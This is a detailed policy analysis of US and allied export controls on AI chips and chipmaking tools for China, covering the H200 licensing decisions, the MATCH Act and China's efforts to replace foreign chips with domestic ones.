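During the Cold War, Western governments settled such disputes in the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. It began work in 1950 and eventually had 17 members, made up of most of NATO plus Japan and Australia. CoCom kept common lists of goods that members would not sell to the Soviet bloc or China. Exceptions needed every member's agreement, so any member could block another's sale of a listed item.

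Members accepted this because they feared the same adversary and most of them sold little to it, but they still disagreed. In 1982 the United States tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment based on American technology for a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to honour their contracts, and the United States gave way within months. In 1987 it emerged that Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had sold the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers. Members also relaxed the limits for China in the 1980s, when they saw it as a counterweight to the Soviet Union.

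CoCom closed in 1994, and the Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it two years later. Wassenaar has 42 members, including Russia but not China or Taiwan. Each government decides alone whether to grant a licence, so no member can veto another's sales. Members agree the control lists by consensus, so any of them can block a change, and they have agreed on few important additions since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

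| | CoCom | Wassenaar |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Soviet bloc and China | No named country |
| Russia's position | Target | Member |
| Adding an item | Consensus | Consensus |
| Stopping another member's sale | Any member could | Not possible |

The Netherlands and Japan can control items that Wassenaar has not listed, as their 2023 measures show, although CSIS says they cannot. The Dutch government controlled immersion machines under a clause of EU law that lets a member state act alone for reasons of public security. A government that acts outside Wassenaar loses political cover, because it can no longer tell Beijing that it is only applying an international list.

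### Smaller coalitions

In January 2023 the United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached an unpublished understanding on chipmaking tools. The Dutch and Japanese controls followed that summer. In September 2024 BIS extended this coordinated approach with a rule covering items such as EUV masks, electron microscopes for imaging chips, and know-how for gate-all-around transistors. BIS exempts countries that adopt the same controls from its licence requirement for those items. In September 2025 the European Commission expanded the EU's common control list to include items that the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement had been unable to adopt.

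These coalitions can move faster than Wassenaar because Russia has no say in them. But they depend on parallel national laws and, unlike CoCom, give no member a veto over another's licences. They also require skilled negotiators. BIS has lost many of the people who negotiated earlier deals, according to CSIS, and has restricted travel to Wassenaar meetings.

### The MATCH Act

Members of both US parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in April 2026. Senator Pete Ricketts' *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (2026) describes the bill's aim as keeping adversaries from buying "chokepoint" tools they can't build themselves. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, the original bill would have banned exports of DUV lithography machines to all of China and named five Chinese companies for restriction.

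The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced H.R. 8170 on 22 April. A substitute text for the committee, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), defines the restricted tools differently from existing rules. A tool is a "key chokepoint" if no country of concern makes it in high volume with capabilities comparable to the global market leader's. The definition depends on what China can make rather than on how dangerous the tool is, so in principle a tool would leave the list once a Chinese company made a comparable one in high volume.

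But the same text sets a minimum list, based on US control entries as they stood on 1 January 2026. The list includes all immersion machines, regardless of overlay. If a Chinese company began mass-producing a machine equivalent to ASML's 1980i, the 1980i would still be restricted.

Allies that didn't adopt matching controls within 240 days would face American controls, with no minimum share of American content required. Engineers would need a licence to service tools in advanced Chinese factories, and "servicing" includes remote diagnosis, software updates and training. The servicing restriction could matter as much as the limit on sales, because lithography machines need constant maintenance and Chinese factories already own many of them.

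On 8 December 2026 the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text of the annual defence bill. Stan (2026), in *Jetten says Europe must decide ‘our own economic future’ on MATCH Act*, reports that the House and Senate drafts both contain the MATCH Act, with 150 days for allies, licences for servicing, an exemption for foreign-owned factories in China and expiry after five years. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, considers this version softer than the original, but he told Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, that it would still stop the use of US technology in several critical tools that companies may now export to China. He said the same bill would ban sales of Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. The House could vote on it within days.

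The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales to China*, 2026). On 9 December he went to Washington to lobby against the bill. The research firm Morningstar estimates that the bill could threaten €5 billion to €7 billion of ASML's sales in China (ABC News, *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban*, 2026). That is 15 to 21 per cent of the company's total sales in 2025, though Morningstar thinks ASML could sell most of those machines elsewhere.

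If so, the lasting loss to the Netherlands would be its freedom to decide which exports to license. Under the April text, an ally could keep its own licensing system only if its policies had "the same practical effect" as a presumption of denial. The Dutch government could still rule on applications to export a 1980i to a Chinese maker of car chips, but it would nearly always have to refuse.

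## What the controls are for, and how each aim moves the line

Officials deciding whether China may buy a chip or a lithography machine need to know what a refusal should achieve. American officials have given four main answers: to keep chips away from China's armed forces, to keep the largest possible lead in AI, to keep Chinese developers dependent on American products, and to gain money or bargaining power. These aims imply different limits, so the United States may need to withhold a chip to protect its lead but sell the same chip to keep Chinese developers dependent.

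### Denying military uses

Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in February 2026 that he wanted "no Chinese military end-users", according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chip Sale Limits to China Is Top Priority for House Chair* (2026). Controls with only this aim would restrict sales by buyer and use, largely regardless of chip speed. A trustworthy online shop could buy a Blackwell chip, but a weapons laboratory couldn't buy even an old A100.

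Officials would also need a different measure of performance. Warhead simulation relies on 64-bit arithmetic, so AMD's MI355X would be far more sensitive than Nvidia's B300, although the two perform similarly on AI work.

The military aim supports a countrywide limit only if BIS was right in 2022 that suppliers often can't tell civilian buyers from military ones. Even then, a cap on quantity would achieve little, because a military laboratory that needs 2,000 chips could still get them from 200,000 legal imports.

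### Keeping the largest possible lead

For years the United States aimed to stay a couple of generations ahead of its rivals in key technologies, an approach known as the "sliding scale". In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said this was no longer enough and that the country had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips. BIS issued its first China-wide controls on AI chips three weeks later.

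A rolling limit and a fixed limit diverge quickly if Nvidia's best chips keep doubling in performance every 17 months. If China could always buy chips three years behind the best, the best chips would stay about 4.3 times as powerful as those China could buy. If the limit stayed at its starting level instead, that gap would grow to about 8.7 times after 17 months and 17 times after 34.

Sullivan presented the controls as a "small yard, high fence", meaning strict limits on a few critical technologies and open trade in the rest. Triolo argues that the yard was never small, because officials also described biotechnology, quantum computing and green technology as national security concerns. That overstates the reach of the export controls, since BIS has never restricted wind turbines or car batteries the way it restricts AI chips. But the controls did expand within the chip industry, from processors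 and some tools to memory, more tools and rented computing power. Each uncontrolled input gave China a way to reduce the US lead, so a policy of keeping that lead as large as possible has no obvious stopping point.

In April 2026, Mast and Rick Crawford, the House Intelligence Committee's chairman, took the aim to its limit by calling for "ending Beijing's access to U.S. and allied technology" (House Intelligence Committee, 2026). By contrast, Triolo cites Kevin Wolf, a former senior BIS official, as saying that export controls were not designed to maintain American technological dominance.

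### Keeping Chinese developers dependent

In July 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, told CNBC that the United States should sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted to the American technology stack". The stack includes CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its own chips. Engineers who have spent years writing CUDA programs face a lot of work if they switch to Huawei's chips.

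This aim puts the limit just above the best Chinese chip. The H200 fits it well, with about 24 per cent more TPP than Huawei's Ascend 910C and 50 per cent more memory bandwidth. The H20 has less than a fifth of the Ascend's TPP and competes mainly on memory. As Huawei improves, the United States would have to sell better chips to keep Chinese customers, even if its own best chips had not improved.

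Chinese companies will also depend on US chips only if they expect to be able to keep buying them. A company that has seen Washington ban a chip and then allow it again within months has good reason to prepare for another ban.

### Revenue and bargaining power

When President Trump announced H200 sales in December 2025, he wrote that "$25% will be paid to the United States of America", as ArcaMax reports. If revenue were the only aim, the government would have reason to allow sales of whichever chips earn it the most, including Blackwell chips.

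Bargaining power depends on withholding something Beijing wants while remaining able to release it. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, made this argument against a bill to restrict the President's discretion when he endorsed a social media post saying that the bill "handicaps Trump's ability to strategically position the USA favorably against China". If the controls are meant for bargaining, the President has to be able to move the limit, so a clear definition written into law would be a disadvantage.

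| Aim | Where the limit belongs | What would move it |
|---|---|---|
| Deny military uses | Around military buyers and weapons work | Better or worse ways to identify buyers |
| Keep the largest lead | As low as officials can enforce, covering total computing power | New ways for China to catch up |
| Keep developers dependent | Just above the best Chinese chip | Progress at Huawei and its rivals |
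| Gain revenue | Wherever Chinese buyers will pay most | Demand in China |
| Gain bargaining power | Around whatever Beijing most wants | The state of negotiations |

### The H20 decisions

No single aim easily explains the government's treatment of the H20 in 2025. The April restriction focused on memory bandwidth. That focus suited the policy of keeping a large lead, because the chip was good at running models. Triolo notes that AMD and Intel received similar letters and that officials applied a presumption of denial.

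Three months later the administration assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In August Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from such sales in China.

The H20 was as fast in August as it had been in April, and Chinese companies were no less able to pass chips to the armed forces. The payment made the sales more useful to the Treasury but did not reduce any military risk. Lutnick's argument about dependence can explain the reversal, but so can revenue or bargaining. If dependence had been the aim all along, the April restriction was a mistake, because it gave Chinese customers a reason to look for other suppliers.

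### What the January 2026 rule is designed to do

Trump announced the H200 decision on 8 December 2025, and the BIS rule took effect on 15 January 2026. The main conditions serve different aims:

| Condition | Main aim |
|---|---|
| TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s | Lead, by excluding Blackwell; dependence, by admitting the H200 |
| Exports of a model to China and Macau no more than half of US sales | Lead |
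| Enough supply for US customers, with no factory capacity diverted from them | Lead, and priority for American buyers |
| No military users; customer screening; disclosure of certain remote users | Military denial |
| Independent testing in the United States | Enforcement of the performance limits; revenue |
| Shipment from the United States, with a 25 per cent tariff on arrival there | Revenue |

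The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that some of these conditions should ensure that China's advanced computing capabilities "do not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States". That is much less ambitious than Sullivan's goal, because China could come very close to the American level without exceeding it. In effect, the rule returned to the aim of a relative lead for chips of the H200's class and kept a stricter policy for better chips.

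Under the 50 per cent cap, a chip that Nvidia designed only for China would have a ceiling of zero because it would have no American sales, so the rule gives companies little reason to repeat the H20 approach. A model's ceiling also stops rising once American customers switch to its successor. If they have bought a million H200s and then switch entirely to Blackwell, China's H200 limit stays at 500,000. But the cap applies to each model separately, so China could buy up to half the American quantity of the H200 and also half that of the MI325X.

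The supply condition puts American customers first. Mast backed the same priority a few weeks after the rule took effect, saying he wanted American and allied companies to receive "the highest tech first", according to MeriTalk. The condition could be hard to meet when components are scarce. Pillsbury's *Trump Administration Takes Several Trade Actions Targeting Advanced AI Semiconductors* reports that John Molenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, warned Commerce about this in January because of a global DRAM shortage.

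The military conditions cover models as well as chips. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must verify that the buyer will not transfer model weights trained on the chips to anyone not named in the licence application, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this creates a problem for a company such as Alibaba, which runs a cloud service and publishes many of its Qwen models openly, because publication would make the weights available to people the application did not name. The condition makes sense if the aim is to keep models from the Chinese military, but BIS did not explain how it applies to open models.

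Testing in the United States confirms the chips are within the limits, though an independent laboratory in Taiwan could check the same figures. Requiring the chips to pass through the United States also makes them subject to the tariff. Pillsbury reports that commentators see the rule and tariff together as a way to carry out Trump's earlier plan to take a share of the sales.

The tariff's scope supports this reading. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) sets out two narrow bands:

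- TPP between 14,000 and 17,500, with memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes a second;
- TPP between 20,800 and 21,100, with memory bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200.

The H200 falls in the lower band and the MI325X in the upper one. A chip with a TPP of 19,000 could qualify for case-by-case review without incurring the tariff. The tariff also exempts chips for American data centres, start-ups, research and most other domestic uses, so it falls mainly on chips that will be re-exported. Pillsbury suggests that an exporter might avoid the tariff even on these chips by importing them temporarily under a customs bond for testing.

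At an assumed price of $25,000 a chip, the tariff on 800,000 H200s would raise $5 billion, only about 0.1% of annual federal revenue. Such a small sum is a weak reason to accept a serious security risk, though it may help officials defend a sale they favour for other reasons.

### How BIS used its discretion

Under case-by-case review, the officials who decide on licences set the real limit, and their decisions are normally confidential. On 19 November 2026, Mast used a power under the 2018 Act to publish some of them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports totals of 3.4 million chips requested for China and more than 879,000 approved.

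The approvals date from December 2025 to May 2026. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) lists 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. If all 879,000 approved chips were H200s, they could complete 29 training runs of 10²⁶ operations at once, each in just over three months. Shipping them all within the 50 per cent cap would require American customers to have bought about 1.76 million chips of the same models.

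These decisions are hard to reconcile with a broad view of the military aim. The Pentagon lists Alibaba and Tencent as Chinese military companies, although the listing does not prohibit BIS from licensing sales to them. BIS may have judged that the chips would serve ordinary cloud customers. If so, it relied on the distinction between civilian and military use that it had called unreliable in 2022.

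The *New York Times* reported a case that raises a more basic doubt about the checks. According to Times of AI's *NYT* (2026), Commerce cleared New Matrix, a Beijing firm, to assemble H200 servers even though its offices were empty and it had ties to Wise Road, a blacklisted investment firm. The suspended 50 per cent rule would have covered New Matrix only if Wise Road and other listed companies owned at least half of it, and inspecting the offices would have been a simpler test.

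Approval did not always lead to delivery. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in July that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s (AsiaOne, 2026, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*). China also requires its own import licences, and the first deliveries under them reached ByteDance and Tencent in August (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). By December Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s. It still earned $2.4 billion in its latest quarter from less advanced chips in China (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

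### Should the United States sell older chips?

Supporters of sales argue that Chinese companies will build data centres whatever Washington decides. If they can't buy H200s, they will buy Ascends, and Huawei will gain revenue, engineering experience and a growing body of software for its chips. If they buy H200s, Nvidia can spend the profit on its next chip, Chinese engineers keep working with CUDA, and American companies learn what their customers are building. The United States can still keep its best chips. Triolo favours a version of this policy, with a sliding scale based on performance, and safeguards for the most advanced technology.

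Critics reply that an imported chip may not replace a Chinese one. If Huawei can already sell every chip its manufacturers can make, an imported H200 adds to China's computing power without reducing Huawei's sales. Beijing can also admit just enough foreign chips to fill a shortage while reserving a market for its own producers. China would then gain computing power without becoming more dependent on foreign chips.

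Opponents of sales argue that computing power is the part of AI that the United States can most easily restrict, since published research and skilled people cross borders more freely. Limiting sales to older chips offers little protection, because buyers can make up for slower chips by using more of them. A model trained for a commercial service can also have military uses. Mast said at a hearing in January that if Nvidia sold its chips freely, China "would likely overtake us in the AI arms race", according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, urged Congress at the same hearing to reverse the policy.

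Supporters of the sales can answer that nobody is proposing unrestricted sales. Under the cap, American customers would have at least twice as many H200s as Chinese customers, as well as all the Blackwell chips. Refusing to sell also guarantees Huawei a market for years, which makes new factories easier to finance. Triolo adds that Chinese developers have kept releasing stronger models despite the controls, and that officials have never published an estimate of the controls' benefits to compare with their costs.

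The cases for and against selling chips to China both depend on whether Chinese factories have spare capacity. While the factories can sell everything they make, the argument against sales is stronger, because imports add to China's total supply. Once they have spare capacity, a buyer who is refused an H200 is more likely to order from Huawei instead. The safest way to protect the American lead would therefore be to withhold chips during a Chinese shortage and sell them as it eases. That is roughly the opposite of what Chinese buyers would want, and Beijing could block the later sales.

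### Disagreement inside the administration

The administration has not settled on one aim. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people, that Kessler pressed BIS staff to speed up H200 approvals. Meanwhile, the Pentagon was preparing to name more large technology companies as military companies. Triolo writes that the Pentagon withdrew an updated list in February 2026 under pressure from the White House.

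The November rule on remote access, by contrast, tightened the controls. BIS announced it the week Trump was due to visit China. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) attributes it to an administration divided over how to regulate overseas sales of advanced chips, and adds that officials were preparing for a Chinese response. The rule is easier to explain as an effort to protect the American lead than as a way to raise revenue or maintain Chinese dependence, since Chinese companies that rent Nvidia chips abroad still pay for them and use CUDA.

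### Bills to fix the limit in law

Congress has tried to take some of these decisions away from the administration. The GAIN AI Act of 2025 would have required chip companies to offer their advanced products to American businesses before selling them to China and certain other countries, as Mayer Brown explains. It would not have limited what China could eventually buy. Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support, and negotiators removed it from that year's defence bill. The January rule's supply condition adopted part of the idea, but a later administration could drop that condition without a vote.

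Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in December 2025. It would give Congress 30 days' notice before BIS licensed exports of advanced chips to China or several other countries, similar to how Congress reviews major arms sales. The Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 2 in January despite White House opposition (Roll Call, 2026). In July, Senator Jim Banks added his version to the Senate defence bill (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026).

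Accounts differ on which chips the original bill covered. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025) reported that the bill included any processor at least as capable as the H20. Tom's Hardware wrote that the bill kept the existing limits, under which Nvidia could ship the H20 to most Chinese buyers without a licence. Nvidia would need Congress to review its H20 sales only if Bloomberg Government's account is correct.

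Beyond requiring notice, the version in the defence bill published on 8 December 2026 would ban Blackwell-class sales to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. It would also require Commerce to license remote access, according to Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official quoted by Shepardson and Freifeld. BIS already requires these licences under its November rule, but a statute would stop a later administration from simply withdrawing the requirement.

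The ban resembles a sliding scale more than an attempt to keep the largest possible lead. If Trump signs the bill in December 2026, an 18-month ban would end in mid-2028, when the B300 will be about three years old. Nvidia's best chips will probably have doubled in performance at least once in the meantime. BIS could still refuse licences after the ban ends, but the law would no longer require it to.

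The 30-day window may also be weaker than it sounds. Congress has never stopped an arms sale by passing a resolution of disapproval, partly because the President can veto one. If chip sales followed the same procedure, the main effects would be delay and publicity. Both could still matter in negotiations, because a President who promised Beijing a shipment would have to defend it in public before it left.

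The defence bill also includes the Chip Security Act, which would have Commerce require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. In a House Foreign Affairs Committee statement, Mast defended it as a way to have "confidence that they don’t end up in the hands of the Chinese military". Tracking can reveal that a chip has moved from a Malaysian data centre to Shenzhen, but not that a military institute is using a chip that has stayed in Malaysia.

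The chip measures have support from both parties, including Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren. On 3 December, Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach them. They still need to pass both chambers and be signed by the President, whose bargaining power they would reduce.

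## China's plans to replace foreign chips

A US licence allows a company to sell chips to China, but the Chinese government decides whether Chinese companies may buy them. In late 2026 it was letting few of the licensed H200s onto the mainland, to advance its policy of localisation, which means replacing foreign chips, chipmaking tools and software with domestic ones. The policy began eight years before the first US controls on AI chips.

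### Localisation and self-sufficiency

Self-sufficiency would mean that China makes everything needed to produce its chips. Localisation is a matter of degree and can fall well short of that. A Chinese data centre that buys Huawei's Ascend 910C instead of an Nvidia chip has localised its purchase, but the processor may have come from TSMC, through Huawei's front companies, and the memory from South Korea. If SMIC made the processor, it used Dutch, Japanese and American machines.

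A percentage of "domestic" chips is hard to interpret without a definition of "domestic". The research firm IC Insights estimated that factories in China produced chips worth about 16 per cent of the country's chip market in 2020, but many of those factories belonged to foreign companies such as Samsung and SK Hynix. Chinese companies' output was worth about 6 per cent of the market.

The domestic share can also rise without any new production. A country that buys 60 foreign chips and 40 domestic ones has a domestic share of 40 per cent. If it turns away half of the foreign chips, the share rises to 57 per cent, but the country has 30 fewer chips.

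### Targets since 2014

China's cabinet, the State Council, issued a national strategy for the chip industry in June 2014, and a state investment fund followed that September. Made in China 2025, a broader manufacturing plan, came out in May 2015. Its best-known target was for domestic suppliers to provide 40 per cent of core components and materials by 2020 and 70 per cent by 2025. That target covered manufacturing in general, though foreign commentators often quote it as a target for chips.

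| Target | What became of it |
|---|---|
| Chip industry sales to grow by more than 20 per cent a year up to 2020 (2014 strategy) | About 19.6 per cent a year from 2015 to 2020, on the Chinese industry association's figures |
| Volume production at 16/14 nanometres by 2020 (2014 strategy) | SMIC began in late 2019, on a small scale |
| Main parts of the chip industry at a leading international level by 2030 (2014 strategy) | Still far off in lithography |
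| 40 per cent domestic components and materials by 2020, 70 per cent by 2025 (Made in China 2025) | For chips, between 6 and 16 per cent in 2020, depending on the definition |

China came close to its targets for growth and technology but, at least in chips, missed its market share target by a wide margin. This was partly because Chinese demand also grew quickly.

Officials stopped publicly mentioning Made in China 2025 during the trade war of 2018 and 2019, but the policy continued. The five-year plan for 2021 to 2025 made technological self-reliance a strategic priority. For the current plan, which runs to 2030, the Communist Party's proposals of October 2025 called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in several technologies, listing chips first. The proposals set no percentage target for chips. Officials therefore avoid missing another target, but outsiders cannot tell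 when Beijing would consider the job done and stop discouraging imports.

### How the state steers money and buyers

The national fund buys stakes in companies such as SMIC and the memory maker YMTC. It raised 138.7 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024, roughly $100 billion altogether. Local governments also invest, sometimes in projects that fail. The developers of a planned 128-billion-yuan factory in Wuhan gave up in 2021 without having made a chip.

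China also uses procurement rules to create demand for domestic chips. Since December 2023 government offices have had to choose computer processors and operating systems from a list of "safe and reliable" products, all of them Chinese. The strictest rule on AI chips applies to data centres. Reuters reported in November 2025 that new data-centre projects with any state funding could use only domestic AI chips, and that projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them. Officials would decide case by case on projects further along. Some provinces also cut electricity bills by as much as half for data centres with domestic chips, which use more power than foreign ones for the same work.

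According to Reuters, Chinese officials also told chip factories in 2025 to buy at least half of the equipment for new production lines from Chinese suppliers, but granted exceptions where no Chinese tool was adequate.

Private companies that pay for their own data centres fall outside the funding rule, so officials have relied on informal pressure. In July 2025, two weeks after the Trump administration cleared the H20 for sale again, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in the chip, which Nvidia denied. Officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20. In September the regulator reportedly told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a weaker chip that Nvidia had made for China. In January 2026, as BIS was moving to allow exports of the H200, Chinese customs officers told agents that the chip could not enter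 the country.

Beijing has published no performance limit for its restrictions on foreign chips, so a Chinese cloud firm that wants 20,000 H200s has to ask officials, and their answer has changed within months. Under the US controls, a company can calculate from a data sheet whether a chip falls under 3A090. Beijing can easily relax vague restrictions when the country runs short of chips, and the vagueness leaves foreign governments with nothing definite to negotiate over.

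### How many H200s arrived

Reuters reported at the end of 2025 that Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s for 2026. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reports that a US enforcement official told Congress Nvidia had sold none by late February. Kessler testified that hardly any had arrived by July.

The best records are the licence decisions that Mast published, which run to 11 May 2026. Alibaba and its subsidiaries accounted for 948,950 of the chips requested, according to Caixin's *美国接受中企340万颗芯片出口申请 仅批87.9万大量未出货* (2026). The total of 879,000 chips approved includes both Nvidia and AMD chips. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists buyers for 272,000 Nvidia chips, including 75,000 for ByteDance. It also lists 300,000 AMD chips for subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent,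 the ride-hailing company DiDi and the video platform Kuaishou. Subtracting those AMD chips from the total shows that BIS had licensed at most about 579,000 Nvidia chips by 11 May. Shepardson and Freifeld reported in July that BIS had since cleared more buyers, including a unit of the telecoms company ZTE.

| Stage | Number | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Applications to BIS | 3.44 million Nvidia and AMD chips | to 11 May 2026 |
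| Approvals | More than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, including 272,000 to 579,000 from Nvidia | to 11 May 2026 |
| Waiting in Hong Kong | About 600,000 H200s, according to two unnamed people | early November 2026 |
| Delivered to the mainland | About 10,000 H200s each to several internet companies | by November 2026 |

ByteDance and Tencent each had US clearance for up to 100,000 H200s and received the first deliveries in August, but Beijing wanted them to keep the rest outside the mainland to help domestic chipmakers, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Regulators told the companies they could send the chips to Hong Kong, which has its own customs system. US export law counts Hong Kong as part of China, so the US can record a chip as exported to China when China does not record it as imported.

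AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) gives a figure of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, which is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $25,000 each, they would be worth $15 billion. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed Hopper-generation products to China in the quarter to 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). That would pay for about 96,000 H200s. Faisal describes the same sum as income from less advanced chips, but the Hopper family includes the H200. The stockpile is also larger than the maximum number of Nvidia chips that BIS could have licensed by May. Later licences and chips that Nvidia had shipped but not yet counted as sales may explain some of the difference. The number on the mainland is probably in the tens of thousands.

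Nvidia then stopped shipping. Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, so the link to Chinese import restrictions is only an inference. Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter assumes no data-centre computing revenue from China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). That is weak evidence about future sales, because Nvidia had also forecast none in August, as Stan (2026) reported in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China*, and then took in the $2.4 billion. That sum was only about 2 per cent of the $115.8 billion in quarterly revenue that Nvidia (2026) announced, so the company can easily leave China out of its forecasts.

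### What Chinese companies can make

Huawei has the strongest Chinese designs. Its Ascend 910C comes within a fifth of the H200's processing power. Huawei's own figures, published in a September 2025 roadmap, put the next chip, the Ascend 950, at a quadrillion 8-bit operations a second, for a TPP of 8,000, more than a third below the 910C. They put the Ascend 960, due at the end of 2027, at 16,000, about level with an H200. Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking many of them. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 910Cs and has about 1.7 times the 16-bit processing power of Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell rack, but it uses about four times the electricity, by SemiAnalysis's estimate.

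Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer, shows how far plans and output can differ. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that Cambricon aimed to deliver 500,000 accelerators in 2026, which the company denied. The research firm IDC estimated that it accounted for 5 per cent of accelerator shipments in China in the first half of that year, or about 100,000 units.

Manufacturing is harder to assess, because SMIC doesn't publish its yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. The *Financial Times* reported in early 2025 that the yield on the 910C had risen from about 20 per cent to nearly 40. *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, reports that SMIC had record revenue of $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026. This is weak evidence about AI chips, since most of what SMIC sells is older and simpler.

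Shipments are not a reliable measure of production. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, yet IDC counted more than 300,000 shipped in the first six months. Kessler may have been wrong, but Huawei also had a stock of TSMC-made processor dies, which CSIS estimated at more than two million. Each 910C uses two dies, so the stock would be enough for about a million chips without any dies made in China.

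Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chip Stocks Rally as US Export Curbs Spur Demand* (2026) cites market expectations that monthly capacity for the Ascend 950 and 960 could rise from tens of thousands of chips to more than 100,000 or even several hundred thousand. If each chip needed two dies the size of an H200's, and 40 per cent of dies worked, making 100,000 chips a month would take about 8,300 wafers, and making 300,000 would take 25,000. At a yield of 20 per cent, SMIC would need twice as many wafers.

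Memory may be the tighter limit. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest DRAM maker, reported revenue of 118.7 billion yuan for the third quarter of 2026, about seven times the level of a year earlier. Its chief executive credited higher prices during a global shortage as well as greater output, so production grew much less than revenue. Most of CXMT's output is ordinary DRAM, but SemiAnalysis forecast in 2025 that the company could make about two million stacks of high-bandwidth memory in 2026. If all the chips Huawei shipped in the first half of 2026 carried eight stacks each, as the 910C does, they used 4.6 million stacks, more than twice CXMT's forecast output for the year. Either Huawei still had imported memory in storage, or the forecast was too low, or many of the chips were models that need less memory.

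No Chinese company sells an immersion lithography machine proven in volume production, though SMIC was testing a Chinese-made one in 2025. In December 2025, Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine that produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government aimed to make working chips with it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more likely.

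Software for Chinese chips has improved most for running finished models, where switching is easiest because engineers need to convert only a limited set of operations. Huawei aims for its Ascend chips to run every AI model, according to The Irish Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s answer to Nvidia AI chips* (2026). Switching is harder for training, because a fault in one of thousands of chips can stop the rest. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascends in 2025, but after persistent failures it went back to Nvidia for training and kept the Ascends to run the model, according to the *Financial Times*. Sugon, a Chinese supercomputer maker, has since opened a cluster that can hold more than 100,000 domestic accelerators, though its size does not show how well they train a leading model. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) still put Nvidia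 ahead in training leading models in July.

### Why the market shares disagree

Nvidia led the Chinese market in the first half of 2026 with 678,000 accelerators (34 per cent), followed by Huawei with 572,000 (28 per cent), according to IDC figures reported in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Nvidia's shipments had fallen by 44 per cent in a year. The Taiwanese research firm TrendForce forecast that all foreign suppliers together would have only 21 per cent of the market in 2026, according to *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* (Deng, 2026).

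| Count | What it covers | Foreign share | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDC | Data-centre accelerators shipped in China, January to June 2026 | Nvidia 34% | Huawei 28%, Alibaba's T-Head 7%, Cambricon 5%, Baidu's Kunlunxin 4%, Hygon 3% |
| TrendForce | AI servers in China, forecast for all of 2026 | 21% | Chip suppliers 56%, internet companies' own designs 23% |

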